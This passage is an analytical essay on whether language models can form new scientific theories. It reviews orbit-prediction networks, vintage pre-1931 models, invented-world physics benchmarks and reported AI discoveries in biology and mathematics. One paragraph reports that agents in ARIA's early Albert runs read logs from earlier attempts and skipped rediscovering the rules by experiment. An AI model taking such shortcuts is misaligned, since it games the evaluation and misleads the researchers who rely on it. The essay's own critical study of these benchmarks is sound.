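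If this was abduction, this one case refutes the claim that all scientific abduction needs a body. But a person supplied the search strategy, the first checks came from the same session's workflow, and nobody has independently replicated the result. Farmer also limits the proposal to recognizing that two structures are the same, and doesn't expect the method to find causes or mechanisms. Einstein's principle might count as this kind of recognition, as Balani and Panda suggest, but Planck's quantum wouldn't.

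The proposed remedy, a world model, provides only a simulation, and Zahavy calls turning a simulation into axioms the critical bottleneck. A language model can already write and run ordinary physics software that shows the elevator floor catching up with the hammer and the feather. A world model that learned from everyday videos also couldn't show that gravity bends light, because the effect is far too small to see in them.

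Zahavy limits the proposal to the physical sciences and allows that mathematics may need a different kind of "experience". This distinction is hard to apply in theoretical physics. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) recommends testing AI scientists on the more formal parts of the subject because researchers can generate and check results there without physical experiments.

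### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

The best experimental support for Zahavy's side comes from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). They simulated planets orbiting suns and trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it hadn't seen.

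Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further on a small set of examples giving the direction and strength of the gravitational force at points along an orbit. A network that had already learned something like Newton's law should have needed few examples, because the law determines the force at all the other points. But this network predicted the forces badly. When equation-finding software was applied to its predictions, it produced a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data. They found a similar weakness with the board game Othello, where networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next instead of by what was on the board.

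So a network can predict very well by combining rules of thumb, without learning the law that produced the data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why, and traced the failure to three features of the design:

- The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it started with no information that neighboring positions were close together. Liu and colleagues gave it continuous coordinates.
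- With continuous coordinates, small errors build up from one prediction to the next. Adding noise to the training data made the network more robust to them.
- The network could see a long stretch of the orbit. Liu and colleagues cut this to the most recent positions.

The first two changes led the network to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. The third led it to represent forces, as Newton did. A standard approximation shows why a short view helps. If **r** is a planet's position and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then

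**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_previous + **a** × (Δ*t*)².

The only unknown on the right is **a**, the acceleration that gravity causes. A network given only two positions has to work out **a** to predict the next one, whereas one given most of an orbit can continue the curve.

These results only partly support the argument. In a simplified test on one-dimensional oscillations, Liu and colleagues found that adding data was an inefficient remedy with diminishing returns, while cutting the number of tokens from 7,000 to 128 dramatically improved the network's map of space. This fix didn't involve a body or an interactive world, but the people who chose the restrictions already knew Newton's laws, which made the right ones easier to choose. Because the networks were small and trained only on coordinates, the results show that good prediction doesn't guarantee an explanation, but they don't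 show that a language model can't propose one.

Djajadikerta gives a historical example of this problem. In the 1840s the statistician William Farr found that more Londoners died of cholera in low-lying districts, and blamed bad air that collected there. The real cause was contaminated water from the Thames. An AI trained on Farr's tables could have predicted deaths well, but the tables had no entry for a waterborne microbe. The London physician John Snow proposed in 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing something, partly because the disease began in the gut. A reasoner that can also draw on medical knowledge isn't limited to the tables' variables, and language models are trained on many medical texts.

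### Giving up a default answer

A new theory often requires abandoning the most natural answer. Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tested this step on its own. In their simplest puzzle, the model fills in a hidden set that lies between one input and one output. With no further rules, the natural answer is a one-element set.

The puzzle then adds an operation on the hidden set, which may have at most three elements. The operation must change something, must undo itself when applied twice, and must leave unchanged the element that the input leads to. One element is too few because the operation would have nothing to change. Two are too few because one must stay fixed, which leaves the other with nothing to swap with. The set therefore has three elements, one that stays fixed and two that swap.

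On longer chains based on this puzzle, three commercial models gave the natural answer in 106 of 108 tries without the extra rules, and the correct new answer in 159 of 162 tries with them. Across all fourteen models and every type of puzzle, the models gave the natural answer only once in 13,300 tries with the extra rules. This is strong evidence that language models can give up a default when a stated rule excludes it. But Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the rules and the form of the answer, whereas Einstein had no rule excluding Newton's picture of gravity and had to decide which assumption to give up.

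### What AI has contributed to physics so far

*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into three kinds: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. It finds examples of AI making the first two kinds, including accurate weather forecasts and a formula for the concentration of dark matter, but finds none of the third.

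Shalyt and colleagues also argue that AI has moved through the history of physics backwards. Early programs searched for explicit equations, as Kepler did, while the most prominent recent systems predict protein shapes or the weather without producing any law, more like ancient astronomers who forecast eclipses from repeating cycles. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this pattern to what researchers have chosen to build, and say it is not a universal law or a strict timeline. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about what AI could do if developers tried to build systems that form theories.

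In contrast to Zahavy, they see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity and cite recent mathematical results as evidence. They think the bottleneck is judging which of many new ideas deserve years of work, such as the decade or so Einstein spent on relativity. Physicists rarely write down how they make such judgments, so models have little text to learn them from, and training also pulls models toward the consensus of a field. If they are right, the main weakness is in selecting hypotheses more than generating them, and thought experiments like Einstein's elevator wouldn't do much to fix it.

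There may also be no comparable theory within reach. Physicists have gone decades without another revolution like relativity, so the empty category could partly reflect the state of physics. Shalyt and colleagues therefore suggest testing AI in artificial worlds with hidden laws, where the researchers know a simple theory exists.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The phrase "LLMs can't jump" could mean that current models fail, that larger ones will fail too, or that no model trained on text could ever succeed.

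| Claim | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Current models don't form new theories of this kind | One of them proposes a new explanatory principle that was in neither its training data nor the prompt, and later tests support it | Shalyt and colleagues found no such case in physics as of July 2026 |
| More scale won't help | Success on such problems rises across models that differ only in the amount of training | Almost none for language models; Liu and colleagues' small networks gained more from a change of design than from more data |
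| No text-trained model could do it | A single clear success by a model trained only on text | One historical case and a theory of how Einstein thought |

Zahavy's phrase "structurally incapable" suggests the strongest of these claims, but his evidence mostly supports the weakest. His essay contains no experiment that varies a model's size. Repeated failures couldn't prove the strongest claim, because a later text-trained model might succeed. Many current models also train on images, so a success by one of them would refute the claim about current models but not the claim about text.

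Leslie (2026), in *Einstein, Churchill, and AI*, objects that optimists can answer any failure with "not yet", which makes their position unfalsifiable. They could fix this by saying in advance how much more training should produce a success, and on which problems. Skeptics would likewise have to say in advance what counts as a jump. Farmer offers usable criteria for proposals that two structures are the same. The prompt must not contain the proposal, and the proposal must state exactly what corresponds to what and have a consequence that others can check afterward.

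One could test Zahavy's diagnosis most directly by giving a language model the same unexplained observations with and without an interactive world model. If the language model proposed the same theories either way, it would probably be missing something else. A model trained only on old texts could suit this test, because its training data would not contain the theory it needs to find.

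## Tests in which the right theory is absent from the training data

A current language model can explain within seconds why all objects fall at the same rate, because its training data contains Einstein's answer in many forms. That is no evidence that it could have come up with the answer, since a model that can only recall general relativity would answer as well as one that could discover it. Telling the model to ignore everything after 1911 doesn't solve the problem, because its training on later history has already taught it that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass is the fact to focus on.

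To test a model on a theory absent from its training data, researchers can train it only on text from before the theory's discovery, or they can invent a world whose laws nobody has published.

### The Einstein Test

The Einstein Test, a proposal from May 2026, sets out how removing the answer might work for a major breakthrough such as special relativity:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
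2. A committee of experts picks a breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance. It assembles what people knew beforehand, and the system may learn from nothing else.
3. The testing team tells the system which problems scientists faced at the time, without hinting at which facts will turn out to matter.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for an experiment that was possible at the time, they supply the result. If the experiment wasn't possible, the system can design another, and the experts have it carried out.
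5. The test ends when the system claims success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up.

The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it. Historians of science, AI researchers and leading scientists in the field would together decide the details, including the time limit and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce. A system that passed could then try to make new discoveries from present-day knowledge.

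Formal equivalence is a doubtful standard for judging an explanation. Hendrik Lorentz had published most of the equations of special relativity by 1904, to explain how motion through the ether affects light and matter. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues point out in *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) that Einstein's contribution was to see that the equations follow from a single principle. A system that tidied up Lorentz's equations might pass the test without having that idea. The assistants would also know the right answer, so they could steer the system toward it when they choose which experiments count as possible.

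Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test with a fixed target. According to Levine, Duvenaud and Radford's *Introducing talkie* (2026), he asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This test is easier than it sounds, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the equivalence principle and a prediction that gravity bends light. The model could therefore read about the step Zahavy thinks language models can't take, and would have to supply the mathematics, which he thinks they might manage. A cutoff of 1906 would test Zahavy's claim better.

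### Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text published before a chosen date. Levine and colleagues built a 13-billion-parameter one called Talkie and trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to then. Relativity was published before then, so they suggest later ideas as targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter (1935) and Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer (1936).

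The researchers' closest test of a new idea was a programming experiment. They trained vintage models with different amounts of computation and matched each with a model of the same design trained on modern web text. Each model saw a few short Python programs and had 100 tries at writing another. The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones but improved slowly and steadily with more training.

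Every correct program from the vintage models was a single line or a small change to an example. In the most interesting case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies its examples with small changes also has a fair chance of finding this one-character edit in 100 tries.

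Michael Hla's project Machina Mirabilis uses smaller models, with 3.3 billion parameters, and aims more directly at physics. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the project's standard model was trained on about 22 billion tokens that included some text from after 1900, so there is a second version trained without that text. The second version is trained on five passes through a collection of pre-1900 physics texts, then on following instructions, and finally with reinforcement learning for "discovery". Rewarding answers that resemble modern physics in this last stage would teach the model the theory it is meant to find. A related model, *GPT-1905*, was trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers. Its training text covers Max Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of electrons but stops before special relativity and the photon, so the model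 could be tested on either.

Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Some documents carry the wrong date, and old books often come with modern introductions or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used software to look for phrases that didn't belong to the period, but an early version of Talkie could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the laws he signed. The 13-billion-parameter version also contains information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A modern introduction to a nineteenth-century physics book could also describe relativity, and a tester might not notice.

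Modern tools can leak knowledge too. The best software for turning scanned pages into text uses AI, and Levine and colleagues found that it sometimes inserted modern facts. To make Talkie conversational, they first trained it on questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies and Claude Opus 4.6 to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, one early version wrote in listicles.

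### The shortage of old text

Talkie also did worse than its modern twin on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at understanding language and working with numbers. Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from the subjects covered by old text and from scanning errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%.

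The supply of old books limits the size of these training runs, even with better scanning. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training uses computation best with about 20 tokens per parameter, which is Talkie's ratio, so one trillion tokens would suit a model with about 50 billion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so such a model would need about 3 × 10²³ operations, some 15 times as many as Talkie. Levine and colleagues expect the larger collection to support a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. In April 2026 they were already training a model at the level of GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, and hoped to release it that summer.

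GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, did about as well as guessing overall when Dalal and colleagues had it judge everyday explanations. If a vintage model of similar ability failed to discover relativity, the failure would be unsurprising and would be little evidence about what a much larger training run could do. Moving the cutoff later provides more training text but leaves fewer discoveries for the model to make.

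Adding text in other languages to the training data would help more than the number of tokens suggests. Einstein and Planck published their main papers in German, so an English collection lacks much of what a physicist of the time would have read. It would also make sense to test a vintage model first on ordinary problems from its period, such as diagnosing a fault in a steam engine. If it can't solve those, its failure to discover relativity isn't informative.

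Hobbyists can afford to train small vintage models. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes training one with 340 million parameters for about $80. It also lists TypewriterLM, which, judging by its full name, has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, close to the date in Hassabis's question.

### Problems newer than the model

A cheaper way to keep the answer out of the training data is to use problems that people solved after a model's training ended. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference. One language model reduced each abstract to the paper's problem, leaving out the solution. Another proposed a solution and revised it using its own criticism and that of a separate model.

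An automatic judge accepted more than 70% of GPT-OSS-120B's solutions as feasible and complete, but at most 19% matched the approach in the paper. The two other models had success rates between 31% and 51%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the models were solving problems rather than recalling solutions. The low match rate is evidence against wholesale copying, but a solution can also differ from the published one because it wouldn't work, and nobody carried out the solutions.

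Success rates also depend a good deal on the judge's standards. When Mishra and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-120B with Qwen3-235B as the judge, the success rate rose from 74% to 84% for GPT-OSS-120B's solutions and from 44% to 67% for Qwen-235B's.

Twenty AI researchers also compared unlabeled solutions to newer problems. When they had a preference, they thought the model's solution addressed the problem better than the published one 73.5% of the time. But they agreed only slightly on this question, scoring 0.16 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

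One problem the models found easy was to design a memory system that could store hierarchical data. Two models independently proposed hyperbolic geometry, a familiar tool for hierarchies and also the paper's solution. A problem they found hard was to speed up AI agents that work one step at a time. The paper's solution came from computer processors, which start on likely next steps before they know whether they will need them. The models suggested storing earlier results and compiling the code more efficiently. Mishra and colleagues think the models are generally weak at carrying ideas between fields.

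AInstein is only indirect evidence about abduction, because most of its problems require a method that would work, not an explanation of an observation. Some of the 2025 papers may also have been online before the models' training ended.

### Worlds with different laws

Inventing a world lets researchers test the most capable models, since it doesn't matter what they have read. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, wrote short everyday descriptions of events in three worlds:

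- In the *F* = *mv* world, a push determines an object's speed, not its acceleration. A block moves at full speed as soon as someone pulls it and stops as soon as they let go.
- In the Aristotelian world, heavier things fall faster, smoke rises because of what it is made of, and the heavens follow separate rules.
- In Decay World, everything measurable about a closed system shrinks by 1% a second. This applies equally to the swing of a pendulum, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the size of a marble's orbit.

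The model first wrote rules to explain all the observations, then restated them so that someone else could apply them, then predicted what would happen in new situations, and finally reviewed its own work. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only its earlier answers. To pass, a run had to succeed at the first three stages, and in the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organized. In the first stage, the model was not allowed to use words such as "acceleration" and "energy", even to deny that they applied.

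Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each tried each world five times.

| World | Runs that found the rules | Runs that passed overall | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 11 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Aristotelian | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Decay World | 7 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the *F* = *mv* world, the models failed for different reasons. Gemini usually reverted to ordinary physics when it wrote its rules. Claude found the rules every time but twice lost or distorted one when restating them. GPT-5.5 passed all three stages in every run but failed three times, only because its rules were repetitive or badly organized.

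The main difficulty in the Aristotelian world was keeping modern physics out of the rules. Any history of physics describes Aristotle's views, so the theory isn't missing from the training data. This world tests whether a model can reason from a theory that its training data nearly always presents as wrong. Some textbooks also use *F* = *mv* to sum up Aristotle's mistake, so Decay World is the only one of the three likely to be new to a model.

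No run passed in Decay World, although seven of the 15 stated the universal rule correctly. Fourteen runs failed at prediction, where the models always got the direction of change right but got the size wrong in 23 of 60 numerical answers. The usual mistake was to assume that energy shrinks by 1% a second and work out the other quantities from it. For example, a speed of 10 meters per second should fall to 3.7 after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. Energy depends on the square of speed, so a model that applies the decay to energy gets 10 × √0.37, or about 6.1. This is a failure to deduce what the hypothesis implies, and it would stop a scientist from testing a correct idea properly.

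The models were also poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 runs with an error in the first three stages, the model's review reported none. Zhang used two language models as judges and had a human settle their disagreements, which was necessary because neither was reliable. One agreed with the human in 14 of 17 disputed cases in the Aristotelian world but only 2 of 12 in the *F* = *mv* world.

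### Finding laws by experiment

In DiscoverPhysics, the model chooses its own experiments, whereas Zhang's models received all their observations at the start. It places particles in a simulated world, receives slightly inaccurate measurements of their paths, and then runs another experiment. At the end it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts the paths. The 22 worlds have features such as forces that fade unusually fast with distance, invisible particles and extra dimensions. The model passes if the program's average squared error on new particles is less than a tenth of the natural variation in their paths and a judge model gives the explanation at least nine points out of ten.

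Given five attempts at each of the 22 worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 at least once and GPT-5.5 passed eight. Both struggled when the cause was hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations improved little with more experiments. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the numbers. This resembles the planetary network that predicted orbits well without learning Newton's law, although GPT-5.5 did find many of the right explanations. Claude improved steadily with more experiments, and it did better when it chose them itself than when a program placed the particles at random.

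ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built a similar test called the Albert benchmark. It has five invented worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes Albert, a system that divides the work between copies of a language model. One explores, one proposes hypotheses and experiments to test them, one chooses which to pursue, and one carries out the experiment. Albert has up to 24 hours and three to six simulated instruments in each world.

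GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Gemini found every causal rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring was lenient. ARIA counted only the best of three runs in each world and didn't penalize wrong rules, so a system could do well by submitting a long list of guesses.

In early runs, some agents could see logs from previous attempts and tried to read them instead of rediscovering the rules by experiment. ARIA points out that this is sensible, since old logs are useful evidence, but it ruins the test. The agency then isolated each run. It also keeps the worlds' rules secret so they don't end up in a future model's training data.

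In Alloy, ARIA's other benchmark, agents try to make the best possible material from 40 ingredients that interact in unexpected ways, and they are charged for every experiment. Letting the agents write their own programs or remember strategies from earlier runs helped surprisingly little and sometimes led to long debugging sessions. Alloy measures optimization more than abduction, because an agent can find a hard material without knowing why it is hard.

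### Noticing that something needs explaining

In Peirce's schema, abduction begins with a surprising fact. DiscoverPhysics partly removes the surprise by telling the model that the laws may differ from ours and that it should find them. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test, LongChang, that gives models no such task. LongChang puts a model in a simulated room with balls and boxes, which it can push, throw or combine with tools of its own design. Fourteen of the 15 rooms have one altered law. The model's report counts as a discovery only if it states the law correctly and the model's experiments support every claim.

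GPT-6-Astra made a discovery in 7 of 42 attempts (16.7%), and the other 11 models made none. Claude Opus 5 also stated the law correctly 16.7% of the time, but its experiments never fully supported what it wrote. The scores of zero therefore reflect a strict standard of evidence as well as a lack of ideas.

One room shows why it is important to follow up a surprise. A force drives a red ball north, but pushing any object switches the force off for a while. GPT-6-Astra was holding a blue ball when the red one began to move by itself. The model abandoned its planned collision test, measured the delay before the force returned, and worked out the law. Gemini-3.7-Flash saw a similar restart but carried on with its plan.

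In another room, a red and a blue ball changed colors when they collided. They might have been swapping colors, or each might have been flipping to the other color. GPT-6-Astra ran the kind of test that the technician in the storeroom needed. It collided two red balls, which would stay red if they swapped and turn blue if they flipped. They stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

Telling GPT-6-Astra to look for altered laws, and giving it a clue about each room, raised its discovery rate to 28.6%. The model had therefore failed partly because it didn't notice the anomaly, but most attempts failed even with this help. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 made little difference because the model usually stopped after about 40. Preventing it from building tools cut the rate to 4.8%.

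Models also reported laws that didn't exist. In the one room with ordinary physics, the judge rejected 36% of reports for false discoveries or unsupported explanations. For example, DeepSeek-Flash concluded that a gray floor tile was slippery because a ball traveled farther on it, but the ball was already moving when it was pushed.

### What a pass or a failure would mean

The methods differ in what they can prove, and in how the answer might get in anyway.

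| Method | What a success would show | Other explanations for a failure | How the answer might get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vintage model | The model can find a theory that changed science | Too little text, scanning errors, missing languages | Misdated documents, modern training tools, hints in the question |
| Problems newer than the model | The model can solve current research problems, if someone tests the solution | A good solution that differs from the published one | Early drafts online |
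| Invented world | The model can find a law nobody has published | Habits from real physics, poor experiments, strict scoring | Old logs, published worlds, worlds designed by similar models |

If a vintage model discovered relativity with no trace of the theory in its training text, that one clear success would refute the strongest reading of Zahavy's claim, even if the model were small.

We can learn more about today's models from their failures in invented worlds, because a lack of training text can't explain those failures. They still need careful interpretation, because trusting ordinary physics is very useful outside these tests. A sensible person who saw a ball speed up for no apparent reason would suspect a hidden magnet long before a new law of nature.

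Successes in invented worlds show less than a rediscovery of relativity would. The designers build these worlds from ideas that physicists already have, such as invisible matter, time delays and extra dimensions, all of which appear in a model's training data. The model has to recognize that one of them applies and work out the details, which is closer to predicting Neptune than to inventing the idea of gravity. ARIA also raises the concern that the results may favor language models if language models help to design the worlds. LongChang uses language models for both design and judging.

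### Whether newer models do better

DiscoverPhysics offers the clearest comparison between generations, because it gave older and newer models from the same companies identical worlds.

| Model | Average pass rate with one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.9% | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% | 8 of 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.0% | 1 of 22 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.5% | 2 of 22 |

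GPT-5.5's improvement is far too large to be chance. It is also hard to explain by memorization, since half the worlds are private and the rest were new. But Wiemann and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, so GPT-5.5 may have done better partly because it reasoned for longer. OpenAI could also have changed the model's size, data or reinforcement learning.

Albert's scores also rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with much of the increase in the six months before June 2026. This comparison mixes models from two companies, and the causes are again uncertain. Zhang tested only one generation of models. LongChang includes GPT-5.6-Luna, which made no discoveries, but Luna was not a flagship model, so its score can't show how much GPT-6-Astra improved on its predecessors.

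Training on such worlds could probably raise the scores further. Wiemann and colleagues note that models pass many more worlds in five attempts than in one, which gives reinforcement learning some successes to reward. They caution that the improvement might not carry over to real science.

Only Levine and colleagues' Python experiment varied the amount of pretraining while holding the design and the source of the text constant. With more pretraining, the models improved slowly at a skill that was absent from the training text. Copying the pattern of a short program falls far short of forming a theory, but researchers could test the same series of models on explanatory problems from after 1930.

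## What AI discoveries in science and mathematics show about abduction

The designers of an invented world can check a model's answer immediately because they know the world's laws, but when nobody knows the answer, a hypothesis has to be tested by experiment. AI systems have proposed several hypotheses that passed such tests, and they have proved mathematical results that people had sought for decades. How much these successes show about abduction depends on which parts of the work the model did and how many of its attempts failed.

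### A repeating pattern in virus DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that copies of its model Claude had found a previously undescribed enzyme system in the DNA of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Human researchers chose the question. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues picked reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, as a test case and asked the model to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins for new systems containing these enzymes.

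*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) describes a search that ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work with them, and sent 19 reports to the human researchers.

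The finding came from a detour in which one agent read the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The agent then counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. The usual software for such searches sorts DNA by features its programmers listed in advance, so it misses patterns they didn't list. Yoon and colleagues traced the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

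Yoon and colleagues named the system ART, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases". It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Its layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists adapted for gene editing. They suggest that the row produces different RNAs, which direct the enzyme.

Anthropic's scientists, who did all the laboratory work themselves, confirmed that the row produces separate short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That fits the hypothesis, but the RNAs could also have a function that doesn't involve the enzyme. Nobody has yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system does for the phage.

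In Peirce's terms, the agent found the surprising fact, but the explanation is still mostly untested. The history of CRISPR shows how much work can remain at this point. Japanese researchers reported its odd repeated DNA sequences in 1987. In 2005 Francisco Mojica and other biologists noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and proposed that bacteria keep these stretches as a record of past infections. Two years later, researchers at the food company Danisco tested the idea. They found that bacteria that survived a virus had added pieces of its DNA between their repeats. When the researchers added or removed such pieces themselves, they changed which viruses the bacteria could resist. The work on ART is roughly where CRISPR research was in 1987, except that it already has a first guess at an explanation.

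Some biologists made a similar complaint about the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) recounts a widely shared post in which one argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the discovery lies in working out what it does. This is fair, but noticing an anomaly is also part of abduction, and models often failed at it in LongChang's simulated rooms. Noticing one was easier for the enzyme agents, because they had been instructed to look for something new.

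The pattern was also less new than Anthropic first suggested. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his team had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but had not published. His team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it for code and drafts, and he worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

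If Mestre's information had reached the training data, the agent might have been recalling the pattern. The signals that respond to repeats and the agent's record of reading the DNA make this less likely but can't rule it out. If the agent did find the pattern unaided, the earlier discovery by someone in Copenhagen doesn't affect how we should judge its ability.

### A hypothesis that matched an unpublished result

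Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, is a set of agents that propose, criticize and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question that his group had already answered in unpublished work.

Some bacteria carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which spread from cell to cell much as viruses do. A phage, which is a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium, and a given tail usually fits only a few species. Yet the same cf-PICIs turned up in very different species, and Penadés asked the co-scientist why. Within two days it returned five hypotheses. Its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs make their own heads and join them to tails from many different phages, which his group's experiments had already confirmed. Penadés found the other four plausible too, and his group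 began to investigate one that they hadn't considered.

The hypothesis had already been tested when the co-scientist proposed it, so this was a fairly clean trial of generating and ranking explanations. It was less clean than it could have been because the material given to the system included a 2023 paper from the same group, which reported that cf-PICIs spread by taking tails from phages. The co-scientist still had to make a short abductive step, proposing that the tails could come from phages that infect different species.

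Penadés also supplied the surprising fact that the co-scientist explained, and he knew that an explanation existed. The enzyme agents detected an anomaly but did not explain it. Neither case went all the way from an unprompted observation to a confirmed explanation.

### Successes without failures

Neither case provides a success rate. ART was one of 19 reports, so calculating a rate would require knowing what happened to the other 18. The co-scientist's match was on a single question, and people are more likely to hear about the questions that went well.

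Suppose a system proposes hypotheses that are right 2% of the time. A batch of 19 has a 32% chance of containing at least one correct hypothesis, and twenty such batches would almost certainly contain one. Twenty batches from a system that is right half the time would too, so someone who heard only that a discovery had been made couldn't tell which system made it. Twenty tests with every failure reported would easily distinguish them, because the weaker system would usually get none right and the stronger one about ten.

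For one protein design project, the published figures include the total number of designs as well as the number that worked. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models started from a long prompt, and two outside firms made and tested the proteins, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of the 1,320 designs worked, or 27%. Anthropic gives 10% to 15% as typical for the field.

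At least one binder worked for 14 of the 15 targets (93%), but this is less impressive given that the models had an average of 88 designs per target. If each design had an independent 10% chance of working, at least one of the 88 would succeed more than 99.9% of the time. The 27% figure is therefore more informative, although comparing it with the typical rate isn't a controlled comparison, because the typical rate comes from other teams working on other targets.

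Designing a binder isn't abduction, because a binder doesn't explain an observation. But researchers who test explanations could likewise publish how many hypotheses they tested and how many were confirmed.

### An algorithm found without human input

In mathematics, models have done more of the work alone. One example is 3-SAT, the form of satisfiability where each condition involves at most three of the *n* variables. Researchers have found faster methods than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. In August 2026, *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a page that tracks the problem, listed the fastest known running time as about 1.307ⁿ, or 2 to the power 0.386*n*.

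Each new record lowered the number in front of *n*. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that this number can't go below some fixed limit above zero. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, proved that it can get as close to zero as anyone likes for large enough *n*, which is what *o*(*n*) in the title means. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there are any, and it makes no random choices, unlike the previous record holder.

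An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, 2026, with no human input. It wrote 14 million tokens in the process, about as much text as a hundred novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation, and the result has a formal version in Lean. The OpenAI model mentioned earlier refuted the same hypothesis that month, and Anthropic describes the two efforts as independent. Estimating how often such models succeed would require knowing how many other famous problems they had tried and failed to solve.

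The idea doesn't seem to have been obvious. The paper's references include three works on octonions, a system of eight-dimensional numbers far from the usual study of satisfiability. Mishra and colleagues thought the models they tested in 2025 were weak at carrying ideas between fields. If the proof uses octonions, as its references suggest, a later model has carried an idea from one field to another.

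It is hard to say how difficult the idea was, though. The physicist Matt von Hippel challenged AI companies to complete an enormous particle physics calculation, and Claude did it within about a month. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), he explains that he chose a calculation because nobody knows how hard a new mathematical idea is to find until someone finds it. A problem may stay open for decades because the solution is deep, or because few people looked in the right place.

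### Whether inventing a construction is abduction

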